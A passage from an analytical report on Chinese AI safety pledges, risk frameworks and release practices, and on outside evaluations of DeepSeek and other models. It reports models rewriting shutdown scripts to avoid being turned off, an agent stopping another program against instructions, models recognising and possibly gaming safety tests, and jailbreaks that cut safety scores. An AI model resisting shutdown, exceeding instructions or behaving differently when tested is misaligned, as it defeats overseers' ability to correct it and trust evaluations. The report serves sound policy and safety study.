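2. To have red teams test models before each release or update, with priority for reasoning and decision-making and for performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law.
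3. To protect training data against poisoning (the planting of corrupt examples), and to encrypt business and user data and control access to it.
4. To monitor the hardware and software that run their models, try regularly to break into them, and prepare for security incidents.
5. To disclose their safety measures and tell the public what a model can do, where it applies, and what its limits and risks are.
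6. To study risks such as bias, discrimination and loss of control in newer systems, including AI agents and robots, and to publish the findings.

The signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", but the document has no deadline, auditor or penalty.

### The Chinese and Seoul texts compared

Singer found similar and "sometimes identical" language in the Chinese and Seoul texts, and concluded that Seoul had probably inspired the Chinese commitments directly. The general promises are weak evidence for this, since any group of companies writing about safety would probably mention testing. The sixth Chinese commitment is stronger evidence. It includes a promise to develop AI that helps with "the most pressing challenges faced by society", and the Seoul signatories made a nearly identical promise about "the world's greatest challenges". This promise has little to do with preventing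 harm, so it seems unlikely that both groups put it in a safety pledge independently.

However, the White House commitments had already included that promise, with the phrase "society's greatest challenges", along with red-teaming and public reports on what models can and cannot do. The Chinese drafters could have taken these items from either the White House or the Seoul text. They did not adopt Seoul's main addition, a set of thresholds with consequences for crossing them.

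| Subject | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | AIIA Commitments, December 2024 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and outside teams look for "severe and novel threats" | Expert teams test before release or update, mainly for general ability and reliability in named fields | Same method, different target |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework; report abilities and limits; share sensitive details with trusted actors | Disclose safety measures, abilities, uses, limits and risks | Close match, but no framework |
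| Organisational structures | Assign internal roles, responsibilities and resources | Appoint a leader and a specialised team | Close match, more specific in China |
| Risk thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain the choice | Set "realistic safety risk baselines" | Much weaker in China |
| Promise not to deploy | Do not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard reduces the risk enough | No equivalent | Absent in China |
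| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Protect data and infrastructure; no mention of weights | Broader in China, with one omission |
| Open-source releases | No separate clause | Take appropriate safety measures | Chinese addition |

Of the Chinese commitments, the one on red-teaming differs most from what its name suggests. Singer writes that both sets of signatories promised red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the second Chinese commitment does not state that aim. A developer could keep it by checking whether its model gives sound medical and legal answers, without testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) also quotes the signatories as promising "alignment checks", a phrase that does not appear in the published English text.

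The "baselines" are the closest Chinese equivalent to Seoul's thresholds. In the Chinese wording, which a 2025 revision retains, the baselines should "fit actual needs". But each company decides what those needs are, and it doesn't have to publish its baselines or take any particular action when a model reaches one.

Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show support for AI after an earlier crackdown on technology companies. This may explain why a ministry-backed alliance left them out, but some Chinese developers did accept red lines. Zhipu had already done so at Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Seoul Commitments two months after the Chinese ones. The domestic text covered 17 companies, including a phone network and several makers of surveillance software, so it presumably had to suit firms with much less interest in frontier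 risks. Western companies also hesitate to set red lines, since some of the frameworks that METR compared name no condition for halting development.

The security and open-source clauses look more like localisation. Many signatories publish their weights, so a clause on open-source releases was more useful to them than one on preventing theft. Singer sees a wider pattern in which Chinese institutions launch a domestic version of an international idea before accepting the international one. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. He argues that an idea gains lasting legitimacy in Chinese politics if people can trace it to Chinese roots.

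### The 2025 revision

On 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several partners released a revised text, the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (CnAISDA, 2025). CnAISDA, the China AI Safety and Development Association, had started five months earlier as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, whose main job is to represent China abroad. Its leading figures include the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who fit Acharya's description of insider proponents well because they have standing both in Beijing and at international meetings.

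The first five commitments stayed essentially the same. In the sixth, the drafters removed the references to agents and robots and added a promise to assess and guard against the abuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues read this as a "possible nod" to catastrophic misuse. The addition brings the Chinese text closer to the Seoul commitments, but the drafters did not say which scenarios they meant. A new seventh commitment covers international dialogue, the exchange of best practices and public education about AI.

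The English version describes voluntary commitments as critical for "gaining the trust of the international community", while the Chinese version refers only to the trust of society. This difference suggests that the drafters had two audiences in mind.

Accounts differ on which companies supported the revision. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that a new website showed five more companies, Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE, joining the original 17. By that count, DeepSeek was still a signatory. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round. Both could be true if the website listed the original companies without their having signed again, but neither account settles this. None of the five newcomers is a leading frontier developer, so the revision did little to extend the commitments to the companies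 that matter most for severe risks.

In March 2025, CAICT began collecting examples of how signatories carried out the commitments. The website summarised 43 of these practices, but Concordia AI found them generic and uninformative about what any one company did. CAICT said it would next work with signatories through disclosure and testing. In January 2026, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance, still described the industry in its preface as urgently needing a comprehensive framework for action. CAICT appears to have been only starting to build a compliance system.

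Chinese companies have continued to sign pledges, though not always about severe risks. In July 2026, 31 internet companies, including Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba, signed a pact on how AI agents handle personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

### The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework

The Frontier AI Risk Management Framework includes the thresholds missing from the industry commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed non-profit research institute that trains its own models, published version 1.0 in July 2025. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety and is also one of the main English-language sources on Chinese policy.

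This framework openly draws on Western work. In 2024 the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should improve in proportion to capability, like a line rising at 45 degrees on a graph. He also suggested red lines, with yellow lines below them to give early warning. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presents the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" safeguards such as Anthropic's responsible scaling policies. An official of China's main economic planning agency later praised the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. Localisation often keeps a foreign idea but gives it a Chinese name under which officials can support it.

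Version 1.0 has six stages, in which a developer identifies risks, sets thresholds, analyses the model, evaluates the results, reduces the risk, and maintains internal and outside oversight throughout. A red line is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is a sign that a model may be approaching it. For biology, one red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". Zhang and colleagues note that the framework pairs it with tests such as WMDP-Bio and LAB-Bench, both from the United States.

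The results place a model in one of three zones. The developer can release a green model with ordinary precautions. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and approval, and a red result can halt development or release. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and evaluates the model again. A yellow line therefore works much like the capability thresholds in Western frameworks.

Concordia AI lists seven risk areas in version 1.0:

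- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
- uncontrolled AI research and development
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

The last four all concern models that might escape human control, and they make this list longer than the lists in many Western frameworks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the scheme to existing models and placed none in the red zone.

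Version 2.0 followed in July 2026. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion document for developers that release weights, includes its six stages, coloured lines and zones. It lists version 2.0's red lines under cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Chemical risks now have a separate heading, and loss of control has one heading where the list for version 1.0 had several. The second change may be mostly presentational, since Zhang and colleagues had already found loss-of-control thresholds in version 1.0.

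Version 2.0 still relied heavily on developers hosting their own models. Its measures for yellow-zone models include checking customers' identities, filtering API inputs and outputs, and overseeing where people deploy the model. None of these works on a downloaded copy. Concordia AI and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, wrote the companion document in November 2026 to address this problem.

The document's main change is that the developer of an open model should test what a well-equipped attacker could get out of the weights by fine-tuning them, whereas the developer of a hosted model can test it with its filters and refusals in place. Open models should also count as dangerous at a lower level of ability, because anyone can obtain them. The document does not specify how much lower.

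| Zone | Version 1.0 | Open-weight companion |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Ordinary deployment and monitoring | Full release of weights, if even maliciously modified copies pose acceptable risk |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and approval | Staged release, access for vetted researchers, or hosting while the developer decides about the weights |
| Red | Restrictions on development or release | Suspended release until a new evaluation |

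The companion also closes part of the gap in Seoul's definition of a frontier model by covering open models whose dangerous abilities "approach or match" the current frontier. A developer a few months behind could no longer easily claim exemption. But models well below the frontier need only light checks, and since the frontier keeps rising, a model may eventually fall into that group without becoming any less dangerous.

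It is also unclear where the threshold lies. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing the dangers of a release with a society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand and recover from harm through measures such as better computer security or checks on synthetic DNA orders. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one society but not in another. But published weights reach both, so a cautious developer would have to consider the less protected society. The document leaves the threshold to "holistic judgment", which makes it hard for an outsider to show that a developer has crossed it.

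### Which Chinese developers have their own framework?

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 and the companion give guidance to developers in general. They don't commit any particular company to test its next model or withhold it if the results are bad. Z.ai's co-authorship is still significant because Z.ai is a commercial developer recommending that its own industry sometimes delay open releases. The document cites the staged release of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 model as an example.

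The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (November 2025) listed no company framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. By December 2026, the main Chinese developers stood as follows.

| Developer | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments | Own framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Its own policy, issued in December 2026 |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | None known; co-author of the open-weight guidance |
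| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | No | Co-author of versions 1.0 and 2.0, written as general guidance |
| MiniMax, 01.AI | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent | No | Yes | None known |
| Moonshot AI | No | No | None known |

DeepSeek is thus the only major commercial developer in China with a published policy of its own. A month earlier it had commissioned an outside safety evaluation, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI have apparently still not published the frameworks they promised when they signed the Seoul Commitments. Signing may be a poor guide to conduct, since Moonshot signed neither set of commitments but weakened the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it.

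### What does "safety" mean in these documents?

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", as in preventing accidents, and "security", as in defending against enemies. The 2025 commitments use this one word where the English version has "security and safety". Official translators chose "safety" for the call for AI oversight in the Communist Party's July 2024 decision, although Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* notes that some earlier documents had "security". That decision grouped AI with cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters.

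Singer thought the AIIA Commitments showed "a surprising consensus" between leading American and Chinese developers about the need for safeguards. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, replied in 2025 that Western readers were wrong to infer shared aims from shared vocabulary. In its view, *anquan* in the Commitments primarily means political security, the protection of Communist Party rule.

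Its main evidence is a national standard for generative AI services that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released a few months after the pledge. The standard covers 31 risks, and the first group is violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the standard, so they knew well that safety testing could mean testing for political content.

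The group also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised government policy instead. Alibaba's model suggested some, but also promoted government-sponsored initiatives. These answers are good evidence of political control over what the models say, but not that their developers ignore biological weapons or cyberattacks, because a company can test for those risks as well as for political content.

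The AIIA Commitments do not strongly support either reading. They omit socialist values, national unity and political content, but they also omit weapons of mass destruction. Two of the six undertakings cover data and infrastructure, and the testing clause concentrates on fields such as healthcare and finance. Taken at face value, "safety" here mostly means a reliable product on a secure computer system. Singer is right that the two groups of companies agreed on teams, tests and disclosure, but that agreement did not cover which dangers were severe or when to stop.

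Other Chinese documents are clearer, and they differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's existing rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophes. The Shanghai framework does address catastrophes. Its section on manipulation might overlap with political control, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also treats harmful manipulation as a severe risk. At the session where the 2025 commitments came out, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

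The internet regulator's own work now covers both meanings of "safety". Under its guidance, the standards committee TC260 wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which includes a principle on preventing loss of control. Its preface warns that AI may improve itself at a speed and in a direction that humans cannot foresee or control. The China Media Project was right that Chinese officials include political security in "safety", but they also use the word for loss of control. A Chinese developer could satisfy the testing clause of the AIIA Commitments using only the regulator's political question bank. That would not satisfy the Shanghai framework, but that framework is voluntary.

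## Do Chinese developers test for dangerous capabilities and publish the results?

Companies that signed the AIIA Commitments promised to red-team each model before releasing it and to tell the public about its limits and risks. Outsiders can check the disclosure much more easily than the testing. In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported how often nine leading Chinese developers had published safety results. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun.

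China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that researchers found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 of the releases, or 3.6%. For nine of those, or 1.1% of all releases, the result was available at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. For the remaining 13, the developers apparently disclosed some safety information, but not a result for that particular model.

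The figure for results published at launch is the most relevant to release norms, because results published months later aren't evidence that the developer considered them before deciding to release the model. Later results can still help customers decide how to use it.

### Private tests and minor models

China Economic Review notes that a company may test a model and keep the results to itself. Moonshot, for instance, has an internal benchmark for hacking skills. In July 2025 CAICT, the ministry think tank behind the AIIA Commitments, released test results for 15 Chinese models, including two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. It rated the risk of one model "controllable", three low and nine medium, and presumably rated the other two higher. It left most of the results anonymous, so a customer who wanted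 to avoid the riskiest models could not tell which they were.

The 857 releases also include many models that nobody would expect a developer to test for severe risks. Companies often publish one model in several sizes, along with compressed copies and specialised versions for images or speech. And the count starts in 2021, before the first safety framework appeared in September 2023.

Suppose, generously, that only 100 of the 857 models were powerful enough to need dangerous-capability evaluations, and that all the published results were for those 100. The share with a result would rise from 3.6% to 31%. But only nine of the 100 would have had a result at launch, and the other 91 would have been released without one.

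No one appears to have counted Western releases in the same way. American companies also release small and specialised models, so they too would score well below 100%. Without a Western figure, the 3.6% is evidence that Chinese developers publish little, but not of how far they are behind.

### AI agents in China and elsewhere

A rough comparison is possible for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as browsing or programming with little supervision. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. The researchers recorded 45 pieces of information about each agent from public sources, had a second researcher review every entry, and gave the companies four weeks to send corrections. Companies sent substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

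One of the five Chinese agents had a documented safety framework. Staufer and colleagues caution that the other developers may follow undocumented standards, and they label such gaps "none found" instead of "none". With only five agents, one more documented framework would have doubled the share. "Documented safety framework" is probably a broader category than the frontier safety frameworks of the Seoul signatories, since no leading Chinese company is known to have published one of those by the end of 2025.

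Developers outside China also disclose little about their agents. Staufer and colleagues compiled eight safety-related entries for each of 30 agents and found no public information for 135 of the 240. Even if all 40 entries for the five Chinese agents were blank, 95 of the other 200, nearly half, would be blank too. Only four of the 30 agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself.

Some of these gaps are less serious than they look. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and the index covers only what developers disclosed about the agent, not the underlying model. A company that builds an agent on Claude may be relying on Anthropic's tests. That is reasonable for assessing what the model knows about pathogens, but less reasonable for assessing an agent that can send emails and run programs, because Anthropic did not test that combination of model and tools.

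### Shanghai AI Laboratory's evaluations

Until 2025, Chinese researchers had done limited work on dangers such as deceptive models and the spread of biological weapons. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their risk management framework together with an evaluation of Chinese and foreign models. For each danger, they considered the setting in which people would use the model, the possible sources of a threat, and the abilities that would enable the harm.

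No model reached the red zone, but the researchers could not rule out that most were already in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. They said firmer claims would need a detailed study of how an attack might proceed. They also found that safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion were gradually declining among newly released models.

The laboratory took ideas and tools from abroad. The February 2026 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* cites the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in its account of frontier risks. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory also used Inspect, evaluation software from Britain's AI Safety Institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the laboratory's findings showed closer convergence with American and British work in risks and methods.

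Shared software is stronger evidence that safety norms have spread than a shared promise is. Anyone can copy a sentence about red-teaming, but the laboratory's staff had to learn the British tool and run models through it. They presumably chose it because it was useful, since few members of the public would notice which software they used.

But Shanghai AI Laboratory was mostly evaluating other organisations' models. Its results show that Chinese researchers can test for severe risks using international methods. They don't show whether Alibaba or DeepSeek did similar testing before releasing the models it evaluated.

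### DeepSeek's disclosures in *Nature*

DeepSeek described some of its safety tests in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company had compared R1 with Western models on public safety benchmarks and its own questions, including in several languages and with attempts to bypass the models' refusals. It rated the safety of R1 by itself as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 was safer in DeepSeek's hosted service, where a separate system screens conversations for dangerous content.

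After publishing R1's weights, DeepSeek also admitted that attackers could get plans for making explosives from the model, that its reasoning might make those plans more workable, and that users could remove its protections by fine-tuning.

The tests mostly measured whether R1 gave harmful answers. A dangerous-capability evaluation instead measures what the model could do for someone who had got past its refusals. A model that knows a great deal about pathogens but always refuses to discuss them does well on the first kind of test and badly on the second. The second matters more for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals.

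DeepSeek published the disclosures eight months after it released the weights, and it added detail about safety in response to the journal's referees. So the immediate pressure to disclose came from peer review, which DeepSeek faced only because it wanted to publish in *Nature*. Developers that announce their models only on their own websites don't go through peer review.

### Outside tests of DeepSeek's 2026 models

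In late 2026 two Chinese organisations published evaluations of newer DeepSeek models. Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, tested V4.1 Flash-1017, which DeepSeek released on 17 October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) calls this an unusual public assessment of a Chinese model by a Chinese group. A month later Concordia AI published an assessment of V4 Pro 0813, the August version of DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model.

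| | Fangcun AI | Concordia AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | V4.1 Flash-1017 | V4 Pro 0813 |
| Funding | None from DeepSeek | Commissioned by DeepSeek for a fee agreed in advance |
| Access | Public programming interface (API) | API, with and without guardrails |
| Subject | An agent's behaviour, in 34 evaluations | Five areas of severe risk, and resistance to attack |
| Interference with shutdown | 39% after a warning; 2% when told to allow it | 40% of relevant cases without guardrails; 12% with them |
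| Signs that the model recognised tests | Often | Often, on some benchmarks |

Fangcun examined whether an agent running on the model would exceed a user's instructions, evade oversight or improperly influence people. The model did better than earlier V4 systems in scenarios involving blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But in one long task, it stopped another agent's program to free up memory after being told not to interfere. Fangcun concluded that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

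Concordia AI assessed V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities in five areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with DeepSeek's April version, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. V4 Pro's capabilities were below those of both the best closed models and the best open-weight models in all five areas.

The main concerns were hacking and biology. V4 Pro could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biological benchmarks and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work or interpret DNA and protein sequences. Its attempts at covert manipulation were easier to spot than its predecessor's. It also avoided persuading people on harmful topics much more often than its predecessor, but less often than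 the other models.

The most striking result came from the tests for loss of control. In a typical shutdown test, a model is partway through a task when it learns that a script will soon turn off its computer, and it has the access needed to edit that script. V4 Pro rewrote the script to avoid shutdown in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. Concordia AI also found that the model had limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, so it would probably have made little progress towards escaping human control. The 40% figure is close to Fangcun's 39%, presumably by coincidence, because the models and set-ups were different.

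The results for deliberate attacks matter more for a model that anyone can download. Testers used adaptive jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get past a model's refusals and change when an attempt fails. Under these attacks, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails raised scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but a person who runs the weights at home can leave them out. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* that FAR.AI, an American research group, had earlier found V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas.

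Even these figures may understate what an attacker could achieve. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, so its results do not cover copies that someone has fine-tuned for harm. Concordia and Z.ai recommend testing such copies in the open-weight guidance they published the same month.

DeepSeek paid Concordia for the assessment but took no part in designing, running or interpreting the tests, and it did not review, revise or veto the findings. The fee was fixed in advance, so Concordia did not earn more for favorable findings. A consultancy may still feel some pressure, however, if it hopes that a client will hire it again. Fangcun had no such tie to DeepSeek, because it received no money, free computing or special access from the company. It could therefore study only what an ordinary customer could reach.

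### When a model recognises a test

Both groups warned about evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Researchers often detect it by reading the model's written reasoning. In one scenario, for example, V4 Pro's reasoning described the situation as probably fictional.

Neo Research, a Singapore laboratory, tested whether models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu could tell they were being evaluated. It used a well-known Anthropic test in which a fictional scenario threatens the model's goals or its continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names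 Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the Chinese models that recognized they were being tested. Neo Research attributed the change to a broader rise in ability, so it is probably a by-product of better models rather than a tactic Chinese developers adopted to pass audits.

This can badly distort a result. Suppose a model recognises 80% of shutdown tests and always allows shutdown in those, but rewrites the script in half of the tests it doesn't recognise. Testers would measure a rate of 10%, half of the remaining 20%. In ordinary use there is no test to recognise, so the true rate could be 50%.

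A test can also exaggerate the danger, because a model that treats the scenario as fiction may resist shutdown as a character in a story would. So the 40% and 12% for V4 Pro could each be too high or too low. Concordia AI checked its logs and found frequent awareness of being tested on two common benchmarks, Agentic-Misalignment and Shutdown-Resistance, and it advises particular caution about those results.

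Test recognition also makes comparisons between versions less reliable. The August V4 Pro looked much safer than the April one, and Fangcun's model looked safer than earlier V4 systems. Part of either improvement could have come from the newer model recognising more of the tests. The same could be true when a Western company reports that its new model behaves better than the last.

This problem affects tests of knowledge less, because a model that recognises a test still needs to know the answers. But a model that refuses to answer a biology question may seem less knowledgeable than it is, and one that looks up the answer or exploits a flaw in the test software may seem more capable. Concordia AI checked for both problems and found some tendency for models to look up answers or exploit flaws, but few clear cases.

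Chinese and American testers now share this problem partly because they use the same tests. Famous benchmarks make results comparable across borders, but they are also the most likely to be discussed in models' training data.

### Adoption or decoupling?

Whether a developer has decoupled depends on what it promised. Seven of the nine companies in the SemiAnalysis count, all but Moonshot and StepFun, signed the AIIA Commitments. Signatories promised to disclose their safety measures and their models' risks, but not their test results, so they can leave results unpublished without breaking a promise. They probably do break one if they release a model after December 2024 with no safety disclosure at all. The headline totals do not separate releases by year, but with 813 lacking any disclosure, it is very likely that many are recent. Most signatories can therefore fairly be described as having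 decoupled on disclosure.

There is much less evidence on testing. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 813 models were tested, or what the tests covered. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, which summarises conversations at the 2026 World AI Conference, reports that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance and not as a research priority of their own. Such a developer might test conscientiously for the content the regulator asks about but hardly at all for biological weapons risks, and the AIIA testing clause would allow this.

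Results across the industry fit this account reasonably well. Concordia AI found in its monitoring report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Filters that stop a model from answering forbidden questions help with misuse, and Chinese developers already need such filters to control content. They have no comparable practice that prepares them for loss of control, such as a model editing its own shutdown script.

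Limited resources may explain some of the shortfall. Several people at the conference told the Asia Society that American limits on chip sales leave Chinese developers with fewer resources for testing and evaluation. This argument benefits companies that want the limits lifted. It also explains missing tests better than missing publications, since posting a finished result takes almost no resources.

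Practice seems to have changed in the autumn of 2026, after the SemiAnalysis count ended. Stan reports that Tencent had the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI test its Hy4 model before release. When Tencent launched the model on 4 November, it said it would publish the weights and system cards (documents describing a model's abilities and safety tests) "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). By SemiAnalysis's measure, a card published days after launch is late. But if the card comes out before the weights, outsiders can at least read it before the company releases something it cannot take back.

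DeepSeek's decision to commission an assessment from Concordia AI is harder to dismiss as show, because the company gave up any right to block the findings and the published report described a model sabotaging its own shutdown. A developer interested only in appearances could have found a safer way to get a certificate. But the assessment came out more than three months after the August version of the model, too late to affect whether anyone could download it.

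## How have safety concerns changed what is released, and in what form?

By spring 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had each made a prominent release decision for safety reasons. Several Chinese developers did the same between October and December of that year.

### Two Western precedents

In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests, because it could not take weights back once it had released them. OpenAI released two gpt-oss models on 5 August, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them.

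To test gpt-oss, OpenAI's researchers tried to make it dangerous. They trained it on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises. The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger threshold. The researchers also compared it with open models that people could already download, including DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. They concluded that gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological ability available in open models but would not substantially advance it.

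OpenAI thus applied two standards. The "High" threshold is fixed unless OpenAI revises it, while the result of the comparison with other open models depends on what competitors have published. Those competitors were largely Chinese, so earlier releases by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba affected what an American company thought it could safely publish.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it hosts, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in free usage. Anthropic wanted defenders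 to repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

Anthropic could set these terms, and change them later, because it kept the weights. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute), developers that publish weights permanently lose some options, including control over access. A Chinese developer that wants to follow Anthropic's example therefore has to withhold, at least for a time, weights it would usually publish.

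### The sequence from October to December 2026

| Date | Developer | Decision | Form of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | Moonshot AI | Removed cyber data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Weights planned by 4 November |
| 4 November | Tencent | Launched Hy4 after two outside firms had tested it | Weights and system cards promised within days |
| 20 November | MiniMax | Reported code-breaking results from an unreleased model | Internal use only |
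| 3 December | DeepSeek | Published its Systemic Risk Management Policy | Separate conditions for open weights and hosted service |
| Early December | MiniMax | Restricted some capabilities of M4 | Hosted first; weights to follow safety evaluations |

In the same period, two American companies paused or delayed training, whereas the Chinese developers changed what a model learned or how they released it. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business news service Yicai on DeepSeek's policy, 刘 (2026) writes that OpenAI announced on 18 November that it had paused training of internal models to meet its safety standards. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January.

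### Moonshot trains a model without cyber data

Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the text it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro and from the model's reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards for success. The model can still write ordinary software. Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would advance "the absolute frontier" of hacking ability.

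AsiaOne reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber benchmark, which involves finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment. A similar version without the safety measures scored 90.5%. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the safety measures doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still completed most tasks. It also did better than its predecessor, so the safety measures slowed the growth of hacking ability between versions without reversing it.

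TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* describes government tests of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Moonshot published K3's weights. An attacker who found K3 useful would probably find K3.1 Pro more useful, even with its cyber data removed.

Unlike a filter on requests, removing training data still affects a model after it is downloaded, but an attacker could try to train the model on the missing material. The 81.0% score does not show how much effort this would take, because it describes the model as Moonshot trained it. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss addressed that question by training the model for harmful uses before measuring it.

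Moonshot's stated aim of not advancing "the absolute frontier" is also easy to meet if that frontier includes closed models, because a developer several months behind the leaders could publish its strongest model unaltered. Moonshot weakened its model anyway, which is better evidence of concern than its stated aim. It must have trained or adapted an unfiltered version to make the comparison, so it knew what ability it was giving up. However, the announcement came a week after China proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, which may have influenced the company's decision.

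### Tencent and Alibaba

Outsiders tested Tencent's Hy4 before its launch, so the results could influence the company's decision. But Tencent planned to publish the model's weights only days after the launch, which left it little time to change its plans if public use revealed problems.

Ma (2026) reports in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that Alibaba and Tencent have disclosed new restrictions designed to curb misuse. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, published the article and presents the changes as evidence of Chinese companies' sense of responsibility. The article does not give the terms of either company's restrictions, so it is much weaker evidence of changed practice than Moonshot's benchmark scores.

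Alibaba still publishes models. It openly released Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December, according to a headline that ran beside TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). The model's name suggests that it has 35 billion parameters, compared with 2.74 trillion for MiniMax's M4. A company can keep publishing small models while becoming more careful about its largest ones, and a count of open releases would not show this change.

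### MiniMax restricts M4

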